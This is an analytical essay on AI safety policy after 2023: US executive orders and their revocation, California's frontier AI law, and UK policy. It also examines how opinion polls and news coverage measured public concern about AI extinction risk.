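Until the government settled on a better technical test, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers had to tell the government what they were training or planning to train, how they would protect it from theft, the results of their tests for dangerous capabilities, and whether they met the relevant technical standards.

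AI companies did not need anyone's permission to release a model. Anderljung and Korinek found it unclear what, if anything, the US government could do if the Commerce Department learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The president had emergency powers, and other agencies had powers over unfair business practices and weapons information, but Congress had not designed any of these powers for this purpose. Anderljung and Korinek thought the public had more oversight of the construction of an apartment building than of the most powerful AI models.

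The threshold was also high. It exceeded the computing power used for any existing model when Biden signed the order, and was ten times the threshold that European negotiators were considering, which roughly matched the most powerful models of the time. Anderljung and Korinek cite an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models was growing by a factor of 4.2 each year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about nineteen months, so the first finished model above the American threshold would have appeared in about May 2025. This is a rough calculation, and companies had to report their plans earlier.

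Most of Biden's executive order was not about catastrophe. It ran to 36 pages of the Federal Register and set out eight principles, only the first of which was mainly about making AI safe and secure. The others covered competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. In the opening paragraph, Biden listed the dangers as fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weakened competition and threats to national security. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, classifies the order as applying primarily to government rather than the private sector.

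Biden's executive order was still the best evidence of commitment from any of these leaders in 2023. He had spoken the least gravely of them and said the least about extinction, but he was the one who placed a legal duty on the developers of the largest models. That duty covered dangers including deception by an AI system. Matthew Barnett had good reason to cite the order two days later.

### What Trump revoked and what survived

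In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, when it was less than fifteen months old. Three days later he signed another order, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, in which he told officials to look for anything done under Biden's order that they should undo.

The duty to report ended there. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule requiring regular reports, but had not finished it. A reporting system that starts with an executive order will therefore last only if the government finishes a permanent rule quickly or the next president supports the system.

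Some of the people and arrangements survived. Biden's administration set up an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept it testing models. NIST signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says these agreements did not require anyone to publish the test results and did not include every leading company. It also describes an apparent shift in federal policy from safety, such as making AI follow human values, to security, such as protecting computers from attack.

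California has the closest copy of the reporting duty in Biden's order. In September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incidents it covers include help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control. Large developers must publish how they manage these risks and report serious safety incidents, and the state can fine them up to a million dollars per violation. The Act is narrower than Biden's order, since it deals almost entirely with catastrophe, but it is much harder to revoke.

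Trump then moved against state AI laws, which a president can't repeal by order. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order from December 2025, told federal lawyers to challenge them in court. One section, reproduced in the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. That section is a little surprising, because the administration had already scrapped one federal reporting requirement and was now leaving open the possibility of creating another.

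### Britain's missing law

Sunak lost the July 2024 general election to the Labour Party, whose manifesto had promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. Two weeks later, the King's Speech, which lists the government's plans for Parliament, included only an intention to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Ministers then put the law off and had not published a bill by the end of 2025.

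Sunak's institute outlived his government. In February 2025 Labour ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, as American officials would later rename theirs, but they kept its staff and its testing programme. Sunak had funded the institute while refusing to promise a law. Labour had promised one, and the delay did the party almost no political harm, probably because very few people had voted on the issue.

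### Trump in 2026

Trump's administration returned to the most powerful models in June 2026, this time because of the risk they posed to computer networks. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, directed the National Security Agency to use secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. An earlier outline had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One (2026), and the White House dropped a stricter version of the order after companies complained of overregulation. The final text bars the government from using that part of the order to make any licence or approval compulsory.

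The Congressional Research Service noted that some of the tasks resembled those in Biden's revoked order. Its analysts also warned that major developers might decline to take part. Legally, federal policy was back where it had been in July 2023, with companies invited to cooperate. In practice, the government could be much more coercive. The analysts mention that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities, a stronger measure than Biden ever took against an AI company.

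Trump's own statements that autumn were harder to follow. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he said in a speech to foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

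Those four statements span 66 days. Someone could have cited only the second and third to claim that the president had been won over, or only the first and last to claim that nothing had changed. Most of them are compatible, since a person can reject talk of extinction, worry about hackers and China, and dislike regulation at once. The order of June 2026 already reflected that combination of views, and it was a better guide to Trump's position in November than what he said in September.

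The task force may prove more important than the remarks around it, but a president can end it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order.

### Did the words let others act?

Even a statement that commits a leader to nothing may make it easier for others to act. In 2016, a White House official who wanted to test AI systems for loss of control would have had to contend with a White House report stating that such fears should have little impact on current policy. In November 2023, a British official who wanted to run the same tests could cite a speech by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. The speech must have helped when the AI Safety Institute asked for money or tried to hire researchers from well-paid jobs in industry. Sunak also took what he called the highly unusual step of publishing an intelligence assessment of AI risks, which officials can cite for years.

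The wording of official documents seems to have spread even further than that of speeches. Weapons, hacking and escape from human control appear in the companies' commitments of July 2023, in Biden's order three months later and in California's law of 2025. Drafters of the later texts could cite an earlier one to show that the list was respectable, and California kept the list after Trump had removed it from federal policy. This is probably the clearest case of lasting influence from the 2023 statements, if they had any, though experts had been naming the same dangers independently and California's legislators might well have included them anyway.

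Leaders' words do not seem to have strongly determined what their governments could do. Sunak's speech gave ministers a reason to study AI and a reason not to legislate, and they used both. Biden did not mention extinction in the remarks that people cited, but his officials still wrote loss of control into an order. Trump called the fear a hoax and had a task force three weeks later. In June 2026 the administration acted because models had become good at breaking into computers, which would have alarmed officials even if no leader had quoted the extinction statement three years before.

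## What did the polls measure?

In 2023, nearly every poll on the subject found that more Americans favoured slowing or regulating AI than opposed it. But when pollsters asked an open-ended question about the country's most important problem, fewer than 1% of people mentioned AI. Akash Wasil and Max Tegmark both cited polls showing fear of AI and support for a regulator or a pause as evidence of a shift, but left out how much the subject mattered to respondents.

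Polls could have been the most independent evidence of the year. Senators, executives and heads of government were reacting to one another, while most poll respondents had no part in that conversation. But their answers are useful only if they had opinions before they were asked.

### Monmouth's question in 2015 and 2023

Both of Wasil's 55% figures came from Monmouth University (2023), whose interviewers telephoned 805 American adults between 26 and 30 January. They asked how worried people were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". A quarter were very worried and another 30% somewhat worried.

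*The Overton Window widens* described Monmouth's result as 55% of the public saying that AI could eventually pose an existential threat. Stein-Perlman (2023) had described it the same way in *The public supports regulating AI for safety*, a day after Monmouth published it. But people's worries don't always match their beliefs. Someone may expect the danger in three hundred years and not worry about it, or worry a little about something they think very unlikely.

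Monmouth had asked 1,005 adults the same question in April 2015, along with several others that it repeated in 2023.

| Monmouth's question | April 2015 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard a lot about recent AI developments | 12% | 35% |
| Very or somewhat worried about a threat to humanity's existence | 44% | 55% |
| AI would do more harm than good | 42% | 41% |
| Thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy | 72% | 73% |
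| Thinking machines would hurt quality of life | 54% | 56% |

Existential worry about AI rose by 11 points between 2015 and 2023, while general pessimism about it did not change. Monmouth reported a margin of error of 5.7 points for 2023. If the 2015 figure was about as uncertain, the real rise could have been roughly 3 to 19 points. People who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing, so news coverage is not an obvious cause.

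Some readers suspected priming, in which earlier questions change how people answer later ones. Before asking about human survival, Monmouth's interviewers asked about armed drones that choose which buildings to attack and machines that run safety systems at nuclear power plants. They asked about both in 2015 too, so those questions can't explain the rise. But the 2023 interview also had new questions about ChatGPT, cheating at school and facial recognition. Just before the question on human survival, the interviewers asked whether AI needed a federal regulator like the one for drugs, which rather suggests that AI is dangerous. Some of the 11-point rise may have come from these questions.

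The 2023 figure is harder to treat as a political event because 44% of Americans were already worried in 2015, when no serving politician wanted to do anything about it. Monmouth also finished its 2023 interviews six weeks before GPT-4 came out and about two months before newspapers reported the pause letter, so its poll can't show how either affected public opinion.

The other 55% figure is the share who favoured an agency "similar to how the FDA regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices"; 41% were opposed. The parties split sharply on this question, with 70% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans in favour.

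### 46% for extinction, 69% for a pause

On 3 April, days after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults online how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, which together make the 46% that strategists quoted. In the same survey, YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Of those who answered, 69% said they would and 13% said they would not.

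Critics objected that YouGov had given only the signatories' side and had asked about extinction straight after mentioning those profound risks. YouGov tested these objections with a new poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. It moved the pause question to the end, let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity, and listed eight other ways humanity might end. The extinction figure was again 46%, so question order probably had not inflated it much.

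YouGov randomly gave each person one of three wordings of its question about the pause. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the original text, and 60% when the text also included the critics' case. YouGov concluded that wording made little difference. But only about 330 people saw each version, so chance could produce a gap of seven points, and the experiment could only have detected a large effect. Support under the original wording had also fallen eight points in about a week. By then the letter was no longer fresh news, and the survey asked different questions before the one about the pause.

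The list of other threats is the most useful part of this poll:

| Possible cause of human extinction | At least somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| A pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| An act of God | 42% |
| An asteroid | 37% |
| A worldwide inability to have children | 31% |
| An alien invasion | 25% |

If a quarter of the public is concerned about an alien invasion, a fair number of people will express concern about almost anything a pollster mentions. Before naming any causes, YouGov asked about the end of humanity in general, and only 43% were concerned, fewer than were concerned about AI causing it. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, since anyone concerned that AI will end the human race must be concerned that something will. YouGov suggested that mentioning a possible cause makes people more likely to say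 they are concerned, and called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating a specific event as more likely than a broader one that includes it.

Two polls found opposite age patterns. In YouGov's April poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 30% of those 65 and over. In Monmouth's January poll, 46% of those under 35 were worried, against 61% of those 55 and over. Opinions are unlikely to have reversed in ten weeks, so the answers probably depended heavily on the wording and on whether the pollster reached people by telephone or through an online panel.

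### Agreeing with a statement

On 17 May, the day after Sam Altman testified to the Senate, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll. It had 4,415 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until January 2024). The statement they responded to was roughly that AI's uncontrollable effects could be harmful enough to put humanity's future at risk. The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future* reported that 61% agreed, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure.

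Ipsos asked people to respond to a statement, and people tend to agree with statements put to them, especially on subjects they have not thought about. Survey researchers call this acquiescence bias. The wording also assumed that AI would have uncontrollable effects, so Ipsos was asking only whether those effects *could* be terrible.

According to the catalogue, Morning Consult found in 2017 that 50% of Americans agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, and 31% disagreed. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list. Only 4% picked AI, while 42% picked nuclear war. The two questions differ, but it is hard to believe that half the country ever ranked AI first.

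GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, found in early 2023 that 91% of Americans agreed that AI "requires careful management", up from 83% in 2018. That statement is so mild that agreement means almost nothing, since people would probably agree with it about any technology.

The extinction statement is a harder case because it makes a strong claim and three pollsters tested it within two months. In June, Rethink Priorities found 59% in agreement and 26% against. YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), from the same week, had 55% and 18%, and a July poll for the AI Policy Institute had 70% and 11%. A majority agreed each time, though its size varied by 15 points. Among those who disagreed in the Rethink Priorities poll, the most common reason was that other problems mattered more, and just under a quarter rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

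### Numbers that depend on the question

Pollsters get much lower figures when they ask how likely extinction is than when they ask how concerned people are. Rethink Priorities found in April that 9% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty.

The June survey asked for a percentage chance by 2100. The average answer was 26%, pulled up by a few people who gave very high numbers. The median was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%. Public First, a polling firm, had asked a similar question in March with six possible answers, and the median was 1%. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of 28 surveys from that year, argued that people's real view must be far below 15%, since they rated several other dangers as bigger.

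The polls differed most on whether AI would do more good or more harm. Monmouth found 9% expecting more good and 41% more harm, while Rethink Priorities found 48% and 31%. Rethink Priorities suspected that Monmouth's description of AI as computers able to think for themselves had made people imagine something hostile. The polls were also taken three months apart and used different kinds of sample, but if people had settled opinions, the share expecting more good would not have differed by 39 points.

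Support for a pause held up better. In seven versions of the question between April and July, it ranged from 69%, in YouGov's first poll, to 49%, when YouGov asked AI Policy Institute respondents about a "legally enforced pause". (AI Impacts lists one other YouGov result, 80%, which is far out of line with the rest.) Support fell as the question became more balanced or the pause more compulsory, but opposition never passed 25% in those seven versions. A ban on new AI research was less popular. In Public First's March survey, 24% thought it was a good idea and 48% a bad one.

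Monmouth found 55% support for an FDA-style agency, which was near the low end of the polls. Public First found 50% and Rethink Priorities 70%. Opposition ranged from 21% in the Rethink Priorities poll to 41% in Monmouth's. A politician could reasonably conclude that most voters would accept such an agency, but not that they would campaign for it.

### Polls with a sponsor

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for caution on AI, started in the summer of 2023 and openly wanted to use polls to "pressure lawmakers to take action". YouGov interviewed 1,001 voters for it from 18 to 21 July. The institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reported that 76% of voters believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

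The institute's poll also measured concern rather than belief. According to the AI Impacts catalogue, 24% of voters were extremely concerned, 19% very concerned, 33% somewhat concerned and 18% not at all concerned. Three of these four options expressed concern, compared with two of four in Monmouth's poll, where 28% chose "not too worried". The institute's voters had no such option. The share who were not worried at all was almost the same, at 16% in Monmouth's poll and 18% in the institute's. Most of the gap between Monmouth's 55% and the institute's 76% therefore probably comes from the missing option.

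The announcement also carelessly gave two figures for the share who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, 83% in its opening lines and 86% in a bullet point further down. The higher figure includes 33% who thought this only "somewhat" likely.

None of this means that the institute faked anything. YouGov did the interviewing, and the full results were public. But a sponsor chooses the questions, the scale and the headline, and journalists rarely look past the headline. A sponsor's stake also doesn't always push results in the expected direction. Rethink Priorities worked closely with AI risk strategists, yet its polls contain some of the least alarming numbers of the year.

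The AI Policy Institute also had difficulty asking about open-source AI that September. The real policy question was whether companies should publish a model's "weights", the learned numbers that make it work. The institute expected most respondents not to know the term, so it sensibly simplified the question. But people who don't know what weights are can't already have a view on publishing them.

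The results on catastrophe are easier to compare side by side:

| Poll, 2023 | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University, January | 805 adults, telephone | Very or somewhat worried about an eventual threat to humanity's existence | 55% |
| YouGov, 3 April | 20,810 adults, online | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | 2,444 adults, online | Extinction by AI at least moderately likely within ten years | 9% |
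| Rethink Priorities, April | Same people | AI is the likeliest cause of extinction | 4% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, May | 4,415 adults, online | Agree that AI could put humanity's future at risk | 61% |
| AI Policy Institute, July | 1,001 voters, online | At least somewhat concerned about a threat to humanity's existence | 76% |

### Did opinion move during 2023?

Comparing different polls can't show whether public concern grew, so the best evidence comes from pollsters who repeated a question. On 20 November, after the extinction statement, the Senate hearings, Biden's order and the British summit, YouGov repeated its April extinction question with 1,989 adults. It found 18% very concerned and 25% somewhat concerned, a total of 43%, compared with 46% in April. The share who were not concerned rose from 40% to 47%. Part of the change may be because the April poll asked about the pause letter first.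 Either way, the public did not become more afraid of extinction during the months that most encouraged AI risk strategists.

Concern about AI in general rose in 2023. Pew Research Center (2023) surveyed 11,201 adults between 31 July and 6 August and asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Of these, 52% said they were more concerned than excited, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. The figures had been 38% and 15% in December 2022, and almost the same in 2021. This 14-point rise in under eight months, on the same question and in a large sample, is the strongest sign that American opinion moved in 2023. But Pew asked about daily life and gave recognising speech and pictures as examples of AI, so someone annoyed by customer service chatbots would count as concerned.

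Rethink Priorities also happened to gather evidence on Tegmark's theory that many people were privately afraid and each thought they were alone. In April it asked respondents to guess what share of other Americans thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. If Tegmark was right about the public, their guesses should have been too low. The median guess was 13%, slightly above the 9% who held that view themselves. Respondents may have hidden their own fears from the pollster and been more honest about everyone else's, in which case the 9% is too low. Tegmark may also still have been right about researchers and executives, who had careers to protect.

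### How much did people care?

A voter can support regulation and never think about it again, so pollsters measure salience separately from support. They can ask an open question about the country's biggest problem, have people rank issues, or try to find out whether an issue changes votes.

AI had very low salience by all the 2023 measures. AI Impacts, citing Gallup's open-ended question, found that it was the top issue for under 1% of people. Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's effects on themselves or society, and 72% answered "only a little bit" or "not at all". In June, after the extinction statement, 68% gave those answers. The AI Policy Institute itself conceded that AI was "less salient" than other topics. A member of Congress who studied these polls in 2023 would have learned that it was politically safe either to vote to regulate AI or to ignore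 it.

Pollsters can partly answer the objection that people had never considered the questions by having them consider the subject first. In 2024 the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland briefed 3,610 registered voters on the issues before asking for their views. They endorsed seven proposals on deepfakes and on harmful decisions by AI, and wanted the United States to work towards an international agency to regulate large AI projects. So support did not disappear once people knew more. But these voters thought about AI because a university had asked them to, and low salience means most people won't do so on their own.

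Pew's figure for concern barely changed after 2023: it was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

### Where AI ranked in 2026

By 2026 AI was a far bigger presence in American life, but hardly anyone named it as the most important problem facing the country. When Gallup (2026) put that question to 1,200 adults from 1 to 19 July, 28% named government and poor leadership, 12% immigration, 11% the economy and 11% the cost of living. Gallup has no category for AI. The nearest, "Advancement of computers/technology", got less than half a percent, although people could name more than one problem. It reached 1% in August and September, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*.

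An issue can score this low on the open question and still be politically important. In July, abortion got 1%, as did the environment and climate change together, and guns got less than half a percent. The question identifies the few issues at the very top of people's minds, but it doesn't separate serious second-rank issues from ones that nobody cares about. It may also miss some worry about AI, since a person who fears losing their job to a machine could answer "jobs".

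Other polls before the midterm elections gave a similar ranking. In a July survey of 3,554 adults by Pew Research Center (2026), voters wanted candidates to talk about economic issues far more than any other topic. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. On election day, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters chose the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues.

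Pollsters who asked about AI directly got a very different impression. Harbath reported in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters thought it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. But voters can tell a pollster that a plan is important without giving anything up for it. The question also ties regulation to jobs, so a voter who had never heard of loss of control could sincerely answer yes.

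It is harder to find out whether AI changes votes, because people are bad at explaining why they voted as they did. In February 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which was behind the July 2023 poll, surveyed likely voters in eight states and ten congressional districts and published the results as *New Polling* (2026). It chose battleground seats, which suggests that it wanted to persuade candidates that AI could win or lose them an election. General support for guardrails, even in a close district, doesn't show that AI could decide the result.

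The clearest opposition was to AI data centres. EconoTimes also reported a poll in which 72% of people opposed having one in their own community. Political Wire reported that in November that year, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. GZERO Media described AI as a "kitchen-table issue" that touched prices, jobs and political power. The law firm WilmerHale added children's use of chatbots to the list of campaign issues. Neither GZERO nor WilmerHale picked out human extinction as an issue.

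### Shallow opinion or a latent majority?

People were already arguing about what the polls measured in April 2023. Sceptics thought that answers to a question about AI ending the human race would never reflect real beliefs, would be easy to sway, and would not affect anyone's vote. Others replied that the polls at least showed which side the public would take if AI ever became a bigger issue.

The sceptics were right to doubt the polls on extinction. A campaign can't rely on a belief that 76%, 46% or 4% of people seem to hold, depending on how a pollster asks. Their doubts were less justified about caution in general, because support for a pause and for regulation beat opposition in poll after poll, from sponsors with different aims, and Pew's measure of concern stayed at about half the country for years. Steady averages don't prove that individuals had firm opinions, since people can change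 their minds in opposite directions and cancel out. But concern didn't fall when the headlines of spring 2023 stopped, as it should have if that year's answers had been only a reaction to them.

Concern remained bipartisan, though many people expected it to become partisan. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, about 70% of Donald Trump's voters and 60% of Joe Biden's thought AI could threaten humanity. GZERO Media reported that during the 2026 campaign, Republicans and Democrats were still almost equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI.

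So there was a latent majority, but strategists were wrong to think it was worried about catastrophe, as evidence available at the time showed. AI Impacts noted in September 2023 that the dangers most on people's minds were misinformation, automation and loss of privacy, and that losing control of AI ranked lower. Rethink Priorities had found in April that expecting AI to do more harm than good predicted worry about AI in daily life much better than expecting extinction did. The researchers suggested that people find it easier to imagine losing a job than human extinction.

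## What did the volume of news coverage measure?

Journalists had much the same priorities as poll respondents, and wrote far more about lost jobs and fake political content than about extinction. Yet Wasil, Colbourn and Barnett all cited news coverage in 2023 as a sign that society was taking the danger of an AI catastrophe seriously. Coverage of AI rose enormously after ChatGPT came out, and coverage of its dangers rose somewhat faster, but articles about AI causing mass death or escaping human control were a small part of both.

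### Six times as many articles

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. The articles cover the six months on either side of ChatGPT's release. That period takes in the pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and ends a day after the extinction statement. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it, which is more than sixfold. (The abstract says tenfold, but the monthly figures don't support that.)

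The researchers then used software to label "semantic frames", meaning the kind of situation a sentence describes and the part each thing plays in it. In a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images, for instance, the software finds a warning, a speaker and a topic. They picked out the frames about danger, deception, weapons and crime, and the share of articles containing at least one rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

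That works out at about 50 such articles a month before ChatGPT and 377 a month after it. If the share had stayed at 37.7%, there would have been about 317 a month after ChatGPT, so more than four-fifths of the growth came from the increase in articles about AI overall. The number of alarming stories would therefore have grown very quickly in the spring of 2023 even if each article about AI had been no more likely to be alarming than a year earlier.

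Some of the remaining rise may also be an artefact of articles saying more about AI. The average article mentioned AI 11.8 times after the release, up from 8.8, which gave it more chances to include a sentence about danger. But danger frames also grew from 1.76% to 2.19% of all frames. Longer discussions of AI can't easily explain that, so journalists do seem to have changed their tone a little.

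A sentence can have a danger frame without presenting AI as the danger, for example if it describes AI helping to catch criminals. Two annotators therefore read 400 randomly chosen sentences with danger frames, half from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. This is the best evidence in the study that the tone of coverage became more alarmed.

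The change in news coverage is much weaker evidence of alarm about catastrophe. According to Ryazanov and colleagues, it came mainly from sentences about particular uses of AI, such as fraud and abuse, and sentences about threats too broad or vague for the annotators to assign to anything specific. The share of sentences in the second group roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one annotator's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. A reader who already feared extinction could easily take a vague reference to "AI risks" as agreement.

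The sixfold rise may be somewhat inflated. The researchers searched for articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, and only about 1% of the Fox News articles they found dated from before ChatGPT. They also left out paywalled newspapers such as The New York Times, which officials probably read more than they read the Daily Mirror.

### One harm story in fourteen

On 8 June 2023 a University of Nottingham blogger searched the news database Nexis for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk", and found more than 2,000. That number means little without the total number of articles about AI, or the result of the same search a year earlier. At the time, many newspapers were also reporting a single remark by an adviser to Rishi Sunak, who said that AI could be powerful enough to kill many humans within two years.

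For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) gathered 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified 16,312 of them as reporting harmful effects of AI, and summarised and categorised the harms.

| Category of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
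|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, deception, elections) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights (privacy, bias, copyright) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health, loss of creativity) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (abuse material, toxic or dangerous content) | 8.3% |
| Existential (extinction, loss of control) | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk appeared in about one in fourteen of the articles about harm and in fewer than 3% of all the articles about AI.

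The existential category leaves out some catastrophic risks. The researchers put chatbots that explain how to build biological weapons under content safety, along with sexual images and hate speech. But even if every content safety article had been about mass death, the two categories together would cover less than a sixth of the articles about harm. The figures are also approximate, because in a test on 1,060 summaries, GPT-4o put 14.6% of them in the wrong category. Because the study pools almost three years of news, it can't show whether existential risk took up a larger share in the spring of 2023.

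Right-leaning outlets gave existential risk slightly more coverage than left-leaning ones (9.1% of their articles against 6.8%). *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a narrower study of six countries, found that 20% of American articles about AI harms dealt with "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". The category's name can mislead, because it covers both an AI that wipes out humanity and a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break. Right-leaning outlets tended to write about mass harm and extinction, and left-leaning ones about systems that didn't work properly.

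They found the same problem with "malicious actors and misuse", which featured in 31% of the American articles. Right-leaning outlets complained that the government might make AI "woke", and left-leaning outlets complained that AI could spread far-right propaganda. The category could also have covered terrorists using AI to make weapons, but very few articles in the left-leaning outlets mentioned biological weapons.

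### Who wrote about extinction in Sweden?

Opinion pages are a closer test of the Overton window than news reports, because an editor has to accept an argument and someone has to sign it. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched the opinion sections of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 pieces that mentioned AI, of which 74 were really about it. Three native speakers divided these up and recorded whether each made a central argument about risk.

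Thirty-two pieces did not. Another 31 concerned short-term risks, such as biased facial recognition, and 11 concerned long-term risks, which the researchers defined as hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence. Both kinds of warning became more common after ChatGPT, but the short-term kind grew more. Politicians wrote 14 of the 74 pieces, and none of theirs was about long-term risk. (The paper's own breakdown by type of risk includes only 12 of the 14.)

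University academics, alone or with colleagues, wrote eight of the 11 long-term pieces. None of these academics was a computer scientist, and four of the pieces came from the same mathematician. Max Tegmark is Swedish and the national media sometimes turn to him as an expert, so the argument had a well-known advocate in Sweden. The study covered only 74 pieces, so it is limited evidence about other countries. But in Sweden, at least, editors were willing to print warnings about extinction from people who were not politicians.

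They were willing to do so before the pause letter, too. On 18 February 2023 the newspaper Göteborgs-Posten published a piece accusing AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later it published another, whose title means roughly "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Moa Johansson, one of the researchers behind the Swedish study, co-wrote the second piece, so a colleague coded it.

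### Did extinction crowd out present harms?

That complaint became very common a few months later. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, said that a "ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problems regulation needed to solve. An editorial in the journal Nature made a similar argument in June, and so did Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, in November. The reasoning is that people and institutions have limited attention and copy one another in deciding where to direct it. But a frightening story about AI might instead interest people in the subject and lead them to its other harms, in which case the attention would come from topics unrelated to AI.

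In December 2023 Erich Grunewald pointed out on the EA Forum that hardly anyone on either side had offered evidence, and tried to find some. Grunewald, who works in AI governance, disclosed being closer to the people worried about existential risk than to their critics.

The main evidence came from Google searches since January 2022. Grunewald built a simple causal model in which general interest in AI affects interest in both existential risk and some other topic, such as algorithmic bias. Interest in existential risk may also affect interest in the other topic, and the model estimates the size of that effect. The estimates are in standard deviations, a measure of how much a series usually varies. An effect of 0.3 would move a topic from an average week to one busier than about 62% of weeks.

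| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | Change in searches after the spring |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender, critic of AI hype | +0.4 | −0.1 |

The right-hand column compares the months after the surge in attention to existential risk with the months between ChatGPT's release and that surge. Interest in most of the topics Grunewald examined held steady or grew, but interest in existential risk and in the people who warn about it fell back towards its earlier level.

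Grunewald named copyright as the possible exception, but the range of likely values for the effect on AI ethics was also entirely below zero. Both effects were small, and searches for both topics still rose a lot.

Grunewald admitted that the model has a serious weakness. It assumes that nothing except general interest in AI pushes searches for existential risk and for the other topic up or down together. A single front-page story could easily do that. For example, journalists who report a warning about extinction often ask a critic to respond, which might explain why Bender appears to gain so much. Grunewald confirmed that the model also linked interest in existential risk to searches for people such as Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, but this only shows that the model can detect an obvious connection, not that it can distinguish a cause from a coincidence.

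The other evidence supported the same conclusion. Critics who focused on present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the spring as before. Their organisations could still raise money. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a five-year grant of $0.57 million in 2021. Biden's executive order dealt with bias, privacy and jobs at length. Grunewald thought the British summit's agenda gave the complaint some support, but that the executive order was stronger evidence against it.

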